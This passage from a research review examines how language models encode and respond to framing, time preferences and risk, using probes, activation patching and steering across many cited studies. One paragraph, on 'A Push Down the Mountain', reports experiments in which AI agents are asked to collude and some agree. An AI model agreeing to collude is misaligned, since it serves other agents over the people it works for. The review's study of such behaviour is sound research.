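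It also isn't obvious that closeness to the future should favour waiting. An early finding suggests the reverse, since fewer words about the future went with more patience. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future in the present tense, than in languages such as English, which usually need "will" or "going to".

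Speakers of different languages may also write differently about saving, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. Changing only the tense seems to have little effect on people's preferences. *Not When But Whether* describes six experiments in which "you get $10 in a week" and "you will get $10 in a week" led to the same preferences.

### Does the choosing model use the closeness?

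Even if a rule predicted choices correctly, researchers would still need evidence that models follow it, because the model making the choice may not use the closeness measured in embeddings.

Text does seem to give models a structured representation of time. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. For the larger models, the same gap between two years counted for less the further both were from about 2025. Separate embedding models also arranged the years unevenly, which the researchers take as evidence that the structure is already present in the training text. (They fixed the reference year at 2025. When they estimated it from the ratings instead, the five models with a fairly clear reference point gave years from 2010 to 2024.)

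Li and colleagues studied similarity, not choices between rewards, and their compressed scale is hard to reconcile with the preprint's exponential curve. Suppose a model represents a delay of t as ln(1 + t) and discounts exponentially along that scale. The value of a reward A is then A × e^(−k ln(1 + t)) = A / (1 + t)^k, which is a hyperbola when k = 1. A model that used this scale should therefore discount roughly as people do. If the preprint is right about the curve, its models either don't use a scale like this for choices or don't represent delays the way they represent calendar years.

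Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a more direct gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from hidden states, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The probes distinguished short-term from long-term answers best at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy. But when they steered the model by adding a long-term direction to its hidden states, its preference shifted most at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26.

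The same model's hidden states also grouped time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, yet these horizons had little effect on its choices. It was asked to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first option could meet. About half the time, it picked the larger sum, which would arrive too late. Its answer depended largely on the order of the options, and raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

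### Steering a model toward the long term

The best evidence that a representation of the future can change a choice about money comes from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) recorded the model's hidden states for long-term answers, such as "What position we want in 10 years", and for short-term ones, such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days". They subtracted the average short-term state from the average long-term state to get a direction from short-term to long-term.

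They then asked the model 768 questions about whether to take a sum now or another sum after a delay of between an hour and ten years. While it answered, they added the direction to its hidden states or subtracted it. These are the results at layer 40 with the strongest steering:

| Steering | Chose the later sum | Average ratio of later to immediate sum at which the model was indifferent |
|---|---|---|
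| Toward the short term | 36.3% | 8.34 |
| None | 54.7% | 2.67 |
| Toward the long term | 80.4% | 1.12 |

The training examples that defined the direction included no questions about money, so the result doesn't just repeat them. Random directions of the same size had smaller effects, and adding or subtracting them didn't consistently make the model more or less patient.

However, the direction may contain more than time, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, as Mráz and Shenk point out. The strongest push was also very large, at up to nearly 70% of the size of the hidden states, and adding a few zeros to a sum of money may never have an effect that large. Ordinary wording can at least shift choices the same way, since Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt was oriented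 toward the future. But a model may treat such a prompt as an instruction, so this finding is weak evidence for association.

The preprint's account still lacks a link between the size of a sum and a direction like this one. Mráz and Shenk's questions would be well suited to looking for that link because they include immediate sums from $30 to $800 while keeping the ratio to the later sum fixed, although the main results average over these sums. A researcher could check whether larger sums move the hidden states toward the long term, then cancel that movement and see whether the magnitude effect disappears. If the effect remained, closeness to the future would not be its cause.

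### Could human biases arise in the same way?

The main alternative to the preprint's explanation of the magnitude effect in people is that large sums make a decision seem important, so people exert more self-control to resist the immediate reward.

Ballard, Aydogan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* by disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in self-control, with magnetic pulses. The magnitude effect shrank in 26 of 27 people. Participants became less patient with large sums, while their choices about small sums didn't change detectably. In the group's earlier work, hunger also made people less patient with large sums, and asking them to justify their decisions removed the effect by making them more patient with small ones.

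The pulses presumably didn't change what the words meant to people, so word meaning can't be the whole explanation, though it could still contribute. Ballard and colleagues name one other account that fits their results, in which people judge an offer by recalling similar experiences. Larger rewards usually come with longer delays, as a monthly salary does, so the same wait seems shorter next to a large sum. Disrupting the brain region might make those memories harder to recall. This account is the closest human counterpart to the preprint's idea, but the association could come from experience with pay just as easily as from language.

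The magnitude effect also depends on how people compare sums. Anvari and colleagues asked people what bonus would make waiting three months for £15 or £1,500 just as good as having the money immediately. The effect was weaker when people gave the bonus as a percentage rather than in pounds. Both versions used the same original sums, with the same closeness in meaning to words about the future. The result fits better with an explanation based on attention, in which £1,500 extra looks much more attractive than £15 extra until both appear as a 100% bonus.

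A system may not need words about time to capture patterns in human choices. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small language model only on calculations and used its embeddings to predict people's choices. The predictions were best when probabilities and values were about as common in the training data as they are in the real world, and they beat many existing behavioural models. This doesn't show that arithmetic alone gives a model human biases, because predicting people's choices is different from making the same choices. But since the training data contained no words about time, the result suggests that part of what looks like an effect of word meaning may come from how often people encounter different numbers.

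## Does a model's internal encoding of a frame change its answer?

Researchers can often tell from a model's hidden states which frame the prompt used. When they change those states directly, the answer sometimes changes a lot and sometimes hardly at all.

### Probes, patching and steering

Building a probe to read a text's frame from hidden states takes three steps:

1. The researcher gives the model many texts in each frame and records the hidden state at the same layer and position each time, usually at the last token.
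2. A program assigns a weight to each number in the hidden state and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum is high for one frame and low for the other.
3. The researcher tests the probe on new texts. With two equally common frames, guessing would be right half the time.

A probe's high accuracy shows that the hidden state contains information about the frame, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the later layers compute a yes-or-no answer from only the second number. If a sympathetic description changes the state from (1, 3) to (5, 3), a probe can tell the frames apart perfectly, but the answer stays the same.

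A probe may also detect something more superficial than the researcher intended. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect cognitive biases in large open models, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. But the two sets of prompts gave opposite advice about mental shortcuts. For example, one set said that similar past cases often predict future performance reliably, and the other said that they don't. The probes may only have learned to recognise the advice.

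Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer:

1. The model reads text A, and the researcher saves its hidden state at one layer and position.
2. The model reads text B, which has a different frame. At the same layer and position, the researcher replaces the hidden state with the saved one.
3. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher compares the new answer with the normal answers to A and B.

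Suppose the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is 4 after text A and −6 after text B. If patching the state from A into the run on B raises this difference from −6 to −1, the patch closes half of the 10-point gap, a recovery of 0.5.

Steering, the method that made Qwen3-32B more patient about money, adds one direction to the hidden states instead of replacing a whole state.

Only patching and steering provide evidence about cause, because a probe doesn't change the model's computation. Patching copies a state that the model computed, but it also copies everything else that differed between the two texts. Steering isolates one direction, but a strong push can create a state that no text would produce. Huang and colleagues used steering to cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but for one group of biases, steering also lowered one model's scores on other tests by up to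 19 points.

### A frame that the base model doesn't seem to use

In the workshop paper *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz looked for a frame that a model encodes but doesn't use. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma had a version sympathetic to the person acting, a condemning version and an abstract version. The researchers measured how much the model favoured "Yes" over "No" as its verdict.

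| Measurement | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best probe for sympathetic or condemning framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average rise in the yes-minus-no score under sympathetic framing | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas in which the score rose | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between framing and judgment directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The scores are logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. A rise of 0.04 multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by only 1.04, while a rise of 12.18 multiplies them by nearly 200,000. In the tuned model, the average score was about −12 for condemning versions, an almost certain "No", and close to 0 for sympathetic ones. A few very large shifts raise the average shift, but even the median shift of 6.83 multiplies the odds by more than 900.

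The cosine in the last row measures how closely the framing direction aligns with the judgment direction. The framing direction is the average sympathetic state minus the average condemning one. The judgment direction is the one that most directly raises the score for "Yes" relative to "No". In the example with two numbers, where only the second affects the answer, the judgment direction is (0, 1). A frame that moves the state by (4, 0.16) has a cosine of 0.04 with that direction, and one that moves it by (4, 1.3) has a cosine of 0.31. A probe could detect both frames about equally well, but the second moves the answer about eight times as far.

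Konrad and colleagues used patching to confirm that the hidden state affects the tuned model's verdict. They took the 83 dilemmas in which the two verdicts differed by at least 2 points and swapped the state at the last token in layer 20. Putting the condemning state into the sympathetic run moved the score 88.5% of the way to the condemning verdict, while the reverse swap moved it 52.1% of the way to the sympathetic one. They attribute the difference to the tuned model's general tendency to condemn, which strengthens the effect of the first swap and weakens that of the second.

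They also tested individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Replacing the outputs of ten heads with their averages over all the dilemmas reduced the effect of framing by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads left the effect at about 12.4.

Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning connects an existing representation of the frame to the verdict, rather than creating that representation. The evidence that the representation had no causal effect before tuning is less direct. They report no patching results for the base model, and their measure wouldn't work well there because it divides by the difference between the two verdicts, which is close to zero on average.

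The low cosine is also only weak evidence that the base model doesn't use the frame. In the tuned model, the cosine at layer 20 was still below 0.05, yet patching at that layer moved the verdict most of the way. Later layers can evidently turn a difference that has little to do with "Yes" or "No" into one that changes the answer. At layer 20, removing four framing directions at right angles to the judgment direction eliminated 82% of the effect, while removing four random directions eliminated at most 23%. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a similar result in three other tuned models, where a direction for the style of moral reasoning was almost unrelated to the verdict direction but still had a large causal effect.

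### Can the base model answer the question?

The base model's verdicts may have stayed the same across framings because the model wasn't answering the question. Given a story and a question, a base model might continue with more story, another question or a discussion. Its scores for "Yes" and "No" would then reflect how common those words are after such text, and framing would change them little.

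*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which also compares base and tuned models on moral choices, includes a check for this problem. It counts a model as engaging with the answer options only if their letters together receive at least half of the probability. *Decoded but Unused* reports no comparable check. A simpler check would be to ask the base model about a rescue and an unprovoked murder. If it gave both the same scores, its insensitivity to framing would mean very little.

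Base models also show signs of responding to moral content. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared seven base models with their tuned versions, measuring how strongly attention heads affected the results on pairs of moral texts. In four small models, the total effect was 13% to 48% smaller after tuning, and in three larger ones the change ranged from −14% to +20%. Each head's share of the effect changed little. The study doesn't contradict the result for Gemma-3-4B, because it used different texts and a different measure, but it is a reason not to assume that base models in general ignore moral information.

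Konrad and colleagues found the framing effect in ten tuned models from three families, including Gemma-3-4B, with shifts between 3.60 and 17.75. But the contrast between a base model and its tuned version comes from one pair.

### Different wording or different facts?

The sympathetic and condemning versions differ in the facts they include as well as in their wording. In one dilemma, a man unleashes a weapon that kills most of the people in the world. He narrates the sympathetic version, explaining that other nations plan to exterminate his people and that he found no other way to save them. A refugee boy who dies with his family narrates the condemning version.

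In another dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut. In one version he "did not hesitate", while in the other he didn't understand what he had to do and couldn't have refused. Consent matters morally, so a change of verdict between these versions could be reasonable and isn't a framing effect in the strict sense.

The paper's controls address other differences between the two versions of a dilemma, but not differences in their facts. The shift was still 10.78 in ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary. When neutral labels replaced the names in 40 dilemmas, the shift fell from 8.96 to 6.19, so some of the effect may come from what the model already knew about the stories.

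The results may also not extend to product labels such as "75% lean". Konrad and colleagues tested 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, where the cosine for moral framing peaked at 0.31, the cosine for these descriptions was only 0.02, though it reached 0.14 in a much later layer. The model may therefore process pleasant descriptions differently from sympathetic accounts of what someone did.

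### Asking which answer is correct or incorrect

Multiple-choice questions allow a tighter comparison because the questions and options can stay the same. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models either which option was correct or which options were incorrect. Both instructions have the same answer key, but models often respond to them inconsistently.

The researchers added a new token with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt. Its hidden state could still collect information from the text before it, and it differed clearly between the two instructions in the middle layers. They then swapped this state between the two versions of each question, across layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the swap:

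| Model | Test | "Which is correct?" | "Which are incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | General knowledge and reasoning | 65.52 → 66.53 | 65.38 → 66.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Chinese medical questions | 77.12 → 80.26 | 74.36 → 77.45 |
| GLM-4-9B | General knowledge and reasoning | 66.47 → 69.21 | 68.74 → 72.36 |
| GLM-4-9B | Chinese medical questions | 75.91 → 76.82 | 73.54 → 77.92 |

The gains were small, between 0.9 and 4.4 percentage points. The sets of questions that a model answered correctly under each instruction also overlapped more, by about 1 to 5 points. The swapped states therefore had some influence on the answers, at least in these two models.

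It is less clear that the swap transferred the effect of the instruction. If it had, accuracy under each instruction should have moved toward the other's. Qwen's accuracy on the medical questions should then have fallen from 77.12 under the first instruction and risen from 74.36 under the second, but accuracy rose under both. This may be because the swap gave the model information from two readings of the same question, which could help whatever the frames are. The two instructions also set different tasks, so the experiment only loosely resembles describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

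### What different frames activate

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, looked inside models for the effects of three kinds of frame, in decisions about moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and conflicting duties:

- Value frames describe the scenario in terms of a particular value. A post with a harmful ideology becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".
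- Time frames describe one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term.
- Vividness frames describe one option in more concrete and active language.

The frames favoured the option that the model had originally rejected. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed, with the percentage for ordinary paraphrases in parentheses:

| Frame | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
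|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Value frames changed about twice as many decisions as paraphrases did, while vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase. Some of the frames also change the information given. "A contested idea" isn't equivalent to a harmful ideology, and the timing of a consequence is often relevant to a decision.

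The researchers used the logit lens to see what the frames activated. This method treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and shows which words it would make more likely. Time frames favored "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral. Vividness frames favored "tie" and "tied" in Llama and words such as "escape" and "silent" in Mistral. Value frames had the largest effect on answers but were the hardest to interpret, producing fragments and words from several languages with no clear pattern. How easily a researcher can interpret a hidden state is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the answer.

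The words may also just reflect the prompt, since a text about consequences "right now" makes "immediate" more likely. Hwang and colleagues therefore intervened on the hidden states. Their method adds a direction taken from the model's description of its own values and removes the four directions along which time and vividness frames change the states most. It also adds an instruction to be guided by core values rather than the presentation. Across all frames, decision changes fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen.

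Because the method also changes the prompt, these totals don't isolate the effect of the hidden states. Tests that left out one part of the method at a time are more informative. For time frames in Llama, the full method reduced the share of decisions that changed from 30.2% to 13.3%, but without removing the four directions, the share was 45.6%. Removing the directions clearly matters. But 45.6% is worse than no intervention, so the rest of the method must have made the model more sensitive to time frames. Part of the benefit of removing the directions may come from undoing that increase. For value frames, removing them made little difference, with 12.8% of decisions changing with the removal and 11.9% without it.

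### Gains, losses and risk

The disease problem requires a link between gain or loss wording and willingness to take risks. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) trained a probe on prompts that elicit cautious or risky responses. They found a single direction, a "risk axis", that ordered the models' lottery choices. Small shifts along this axis changed the choices as expected.

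The same push toward risk-seeking also made the models more patient, whereas in people patience tends to go with caution. So the internal direction that controls the models' risk-taking relates to other preferences differently than risk attitudes do in people. Because the experiment started from cautious and risky responses, it does not show whether the word "die" moves a model along this direction any more than "saved" does.

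*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) intervened more directly on gain and loss wording, using requests that asked an AI agent to collude. At each of the four layers examined, between 23 and 59 components of the hidden state distinguished loss wording from gain wording. Most of the components that distinguished agents that agreed to collude from agents that didn't were not among these. Adding a "loss" direction at layer 12 didn't change the agent's opening decision, although the researchers had predicted it would make the agent more likely to agree. They could steer the decision in other ways, and they concluded that the frame influences the agent through what accumulates over the conversation.

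*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a similar gap with money already won or lost. Earlier research found that people take less risk after a loss they have had to settle (a realised loss) than after one that exists only on paper. A probe could read from the model's hidden states whether an outcome was realised, but steering along the probe's direction didn't reliably change how much risk the model took. Without steering, the model made larger bets after realised losses, the opposite of the human pattern.

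Steering can fail even when the model uses the frame, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction. In *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier version of the moral framing project, steering Gemma 3 4B along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference between verdicts. In the later paper, copying the whole hidden state recovered most of the difference, so a frame can have a strong effect that no single direction captures.

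The effect of subtracting framing directions also depends on the strength of the subtraction. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026), moderate subtraction made several models less likely to offer interpretations, but stronger subtraction partly reversed this in some of them. Testing only one strength may therefore give a misleading result.

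### Good news and bad news

Models may process positive and negative valence in different places. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small tuned models sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", a version with "rejected", and a neutral version about receiving an email. He then patched hidden states from the good or bad news into the run on the neutral sentence and measured whether the next word was more likely to be one like "congratulations" or one like "sorry".

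Bad news had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the layers, and good news 53% to 66% of the way. Venkatesh suggests that "rejected" and "failed" are recognisable as bad news from the word alone, while good news may require more context. Steering at a moderate strength by adding the good-news direction made the response to neutral sentences more positive in 92% to 100% of cases, which supports a causal role for valence.

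If the same is true of "saved" and "die", a researcher who patches only one layer could find an effect for one wording and miss it for the other. But acceptance and rejection are different events, not two descriptions of one event, and "congratulations" suits only one of them. The measure is also lopsided because most of its negative words are neutral, such as "okay", "noted" and "received". The experiment shows that models use valence to produce a fitting reply, but not that valence decides their choice between two equivalent options.

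### Valence without any change in the text

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, come closest to testing whether valence alone can decide a choice. The model first described its experience of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without any steering. The researchers then had the model process the same text again, steering it toward a good or bad state only during the passages about one zone. They then turned off the steering and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

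The text was identical in every condition, and only the cache differed. The cache is where a model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, to avoid recalculating them. More positive steering made the model favour the steered zone more, and negative steering had the opposite effect. Steering along random directions, or along directions for contrasts such as indoors and outdoors, had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked the model which zone it would avoid, the preference reversed.

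The effect was robust in five of seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-32B it appeared only with the question about avoiding a zone, and in Gemma-3-27B it shrank at the strongest doses. Most models could still repeat the passages accurately after steering, so steering hadn't simply erased their information about each zone.

This is good evidence that a positive or negative internal state can produce a preference, as the association account of attribute framing requires. However, the researchers induced that state artificially, and the zones had no other properties. A label such as "75% lean" may produce a much weaker state, and the model's preference can also depend on the price, the brand and everything else it knows about beef.

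The effect doesn't seem to depend on the model treating the experience as its own. In the three models tested, steering moved the model's choice by 0.99 to 1.08 times as much when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visit. Steering also changed predictions about Sam, who had been to neither zone. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the valence mainly becomes a property of the zone. This fits association well, since "lean" is supposed to make the beef seem better to anyone.

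When OLMo-2-32B had a tool for removing steering, it removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for steering along random directions. Berg and Kaiser write that their results neither establish nor rule out that the models experience anything.

They also traced the effect through the training of OLMo-2-32B. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, grew somewhat after training on example answers, and came close to its final size after preference training (direct preference optimisation). The valence direction hardly changed, with cosines close to 1 between the stages. As in *Decoded but Unused*, training seems to have changed how the model used a representation it already had.

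The training stage may differ for other kinds of content. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 models and also found the representation of moral endorsement in base models, but reports that training on example answers, not the later training on preferences, reshaped it.

The OLMo result has a familiar weakness, which is that visible text also barely influenced the base model, even when one zone had much more pleasant descriptions than the other. The model may not have been choosing between the zones at all, so the absence of a hidden effect isn't surprising.

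### Is encoding a frame enough?

The second link in the inheritance claim is that a human-like semantic structure is enough to produce framing effects. The base models of Gemma and OLMo look like counterexamples, since they encode sympathy or valence much as their tuned versions do, but this encoding hardly affects their answers. But if they can't do the task, a defender of the claim can reply that the structure would affect any model capable of choosing.

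That reply doesn't work for tuned models. In *Framing Matters*, Llama and Mistral had no trouble choosing between the options, and vivid language could be detected in their hidden states, yet it changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Encoding a frame is therefore not enough to change the answer. The later layers also have to use the encoded difference to compute the choice, and whether they do seems to depend on the kind of frame, the question and the model's training.

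This leaves open whether the encoding causes the framing gaps in the disease problem. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B would be good models to test, because their parameters are openly available and their gaps were the largest that Chandramouli and Gernand found. A researcher could copy the hidden state at the end of "200 people will be saved" into the run on "400 people will die" and measure how much the gap shrinks. Copying only the part that corresponds to valence would then show whether the gap comes from the pleasantness of the words or from another difference between the sentences, such as the number.

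## How do later stages of training change framing sensitivity?

Later training can greatly change a language model's choices, but it isn't clear that any stage reliably removes framing effects. The biases a model shows after instruction tuning depend more on the base model than on the tuning data. Models trained to reason choose between gambles much more consistently than conversational models, but the main evidence comes from problems in which the facts change along with the wording.

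### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether a chatbot's biases come from pretraining or later tuning by swapping the tuning data between two models. They tuned the base versions of OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two datasets: Tulu-2, the conversations used for OLMo's instruction-tuned version, and Flan, the collection of tasks used for T5's. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, because chance differences in training can also change a model's biases.

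Itzhak and colleagues then scored every model on 32 biases, including framing. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a biasing one. A model's 32 scores should be most similar to those of models tuned on the same data if biases come mainly from that data, or to those of models with the same base if biases come mainly from pretraining.

The base model mattered more than the tuning data. The average distance between two models' lists was 12% larger when the models had different bases than when they shared one, but only 4% larger when they had different tuning data than when they had the same data. The base also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned.

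One of the 32 biases is the certainty effect, a tendency to give certain outcomes extra weight. The base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.00 and 0.09, and with their original tuning they scored −0.13 and 0.17, so tuning moved their scores in opposite directions. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 had positive ones. Tuning seems to bring out a bias whose direction depends on the base model, which fits the evidence from hidden states that tuning connects existing representations to the answer.

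This gives some support to the idea that models inherit their biases from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the biases come from human text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. More importantly, the experiment explains why the models differ from each other, not why they are biased at all. If both models had acquired the same framing effect from human text, or if every kind of instruction tuning produced it, the effect would not add to the distance between them. The distances also combine all 32 biases, and framing may not follow the overall pattern.

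### Choices between matched gambles

Many developers now add training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning models of this kind with conversational ones, using 20 models and 360 people. Everyone chose between the same three pairs of options:

| Pair | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
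| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 |

The amounts were winnings in the gain version and losses in the loss version. The prompts also presented the options in both orders, with and without a request to explain the choice, and sometimes gave a list of past payoffs instead of a stated probability.

The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an idealised agent that always picks the higher average payoff. This correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. Neither group chose much like people, and the reasoning models were less like them than the conversational models were. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest among the leading models, but its choices correlated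 with people's at only 0.42.

Ge and colleagues measure sensitivity to gains and losses with a score called frame consistency:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p(gain) is how often someone picks a given option when the amounts are winnings, and p(loss) is how often they pick it when the amounts are losses. Suppose a model picks an 80% chance of 5,000 in 90% of runs when the 5,000 is a gain and in 40% when it is a loss. Its consistency for this pair is 1 − |0.9 − (1 − 0.4)| = 0.7.

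The formula subtracts p(loss) from 1 because a consistent chooser should switch options when gains become losses. The gamble in this pair wins or loses 4,000 on average, which is better than winning 3,500 but worse than losing 3,500. By this measure, the reasoning models were nearly insensitive to whether they faced gains or losses. The conversational models were highly sensitive, considerably more so than people, which surprised the researchers.

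### Is this a framing effect?

Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so this is not a framing effect in the sense of the disease problem, where only the description changes. The difference matters, because the formula can give a high score to someone with a large framing effect and a low score to someone with none. Applied to the disease problem, it gives these results:

| Choices | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap | Frame consistency |
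|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the original experiment | 72% | 22% | 50 points | 0.94 |
| Someone who always takes the sure option | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 |
| A group that is evenly split both times | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1 |

This makes the result for people less surprising. Prospect theory predicts that people will choose the certain 3,500 when the options are framed as gains and the gamble when they are framed as losses, and the formula counts this reversal as consistent. A group split between the options also scores well, and the people in the experiment were much less decisive than the models. So the comparison doesn't show that people are less prone to framing effects than conversational models.

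It also doesn't show that reasoning models are immune to framing. A model that picks the option with the higher average payoff has a clear answer to all three of these pairs. In the disease problem, however, both options save 200 people on average, so that rule gives a tie, and the words "saved" and "die" could still affect which option the model picks.

Chandramouli and Gernand left reasoning models out of their study of whether reading more information reduces the framing gap, because Ge and colleagues had found those models largely insensitive to framing. Some of the best evidence on wording alone therefore covers only models that answer directly.

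### What made the difference?

Ge and colleagues did find a large change in how models choose, and they used open models to look for its cause. Some developers release a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model. For each version, the researchers fitted a form of prospect theory that includes decisiveness, or how reliably a chooser picks the option it values more. They limited this number to between 0.01, which is practically random choice, and 1,000:

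| Model | Gains, conversational | Gains, reasoning | Losses, conversational | Losses, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 | 726 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 | 1,000 | 121 | 1,000 |

The versions trained in mathematical reasoning were far more decisive than the others, especially about losses. The others behaved like conversational models, so Ge and colleagues conclude that this training is a key cause of the difference.

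Olmo also allowed a comparison of successive training stages. The reasoning version was already close to its final behaviour after the first stage, in which it learned from example answers. Later training on preferences and on problems with checkable answers did not systematically change its choices when the prompt stated the probabilities.

The conversational Olmo complicates this explanation. Its developers built it from the reasoning version as it stood after that first stage, so it had already learned from the reasoning examples, but further training made it less decisive again. Mathematical training may therefore matter mainly because it leads a model to reason when asked a question. If so, other training can undo the effect.

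Asking a conversational model to reason is not an adequate substitute for this training. Requesting a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the agent that maximises average payoff, but requesting a mathematical explanation often worked less well. The benefits of the training were also less reliable when the options appeared as past payoffs, where Qwen2.5-Math's decisiveness fell to 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses.

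### Turning reasoning on and off

Comparing two versions of a model mixes the effect of training with the effect of thinking longer. Kraishan (2026, *The Long Road to the Same Answer*) partly separated them by switching reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 without changing their parameters. The study also compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking with conversational models from the same families. The test had 30 workplace decisions covering six biases, each written in two versions with the same relevant information.

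Reasoning didn't reduce bias. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), bias was 0.03 higher with reasoning than without, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any of the models either. In the five framing problems, all seven models moved in the opposite direction from people.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 were among the most consistent models in the gambling experiment, so the choice of models can't easily explain why the two studies disagree. The difference in tasks probably can, because a model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated amounts and probabilities but usually can't do so for a manager's decision on an 11-point scale.

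Kraishan's evidence on framing is thin, though. It comes from only five problems, and the reversed direction conflicts with the human-like direction that Chandramouli and Gernand found in all six of their models. GPT-5.1 also used only about 117 tokens of reasoning per question, even when the limit was 8,192. Kraishan cites an earlier study by Knipper and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, resisted framing more than other models did.

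### More advanced and more human-like

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a trend that seems to contradict the gambling results. They put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models from four companies. Six questions were about preferences, such as how much risk to accept, and ten were about beliefs, such as how likely something is given the evidence. The researchers classified each answer as rational, as the error most people make, or as neither.

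As models became larger or more advanced, their answers about beliefs became more rational, but their answers about preferences became more human-like:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 |

| Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 |
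| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 |

(Across all four companies, the increase in human-like preferences with size alone was not statistically significant.)

One of the preference questions is a framing problem in the strict sense. In the first version, someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 and having an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

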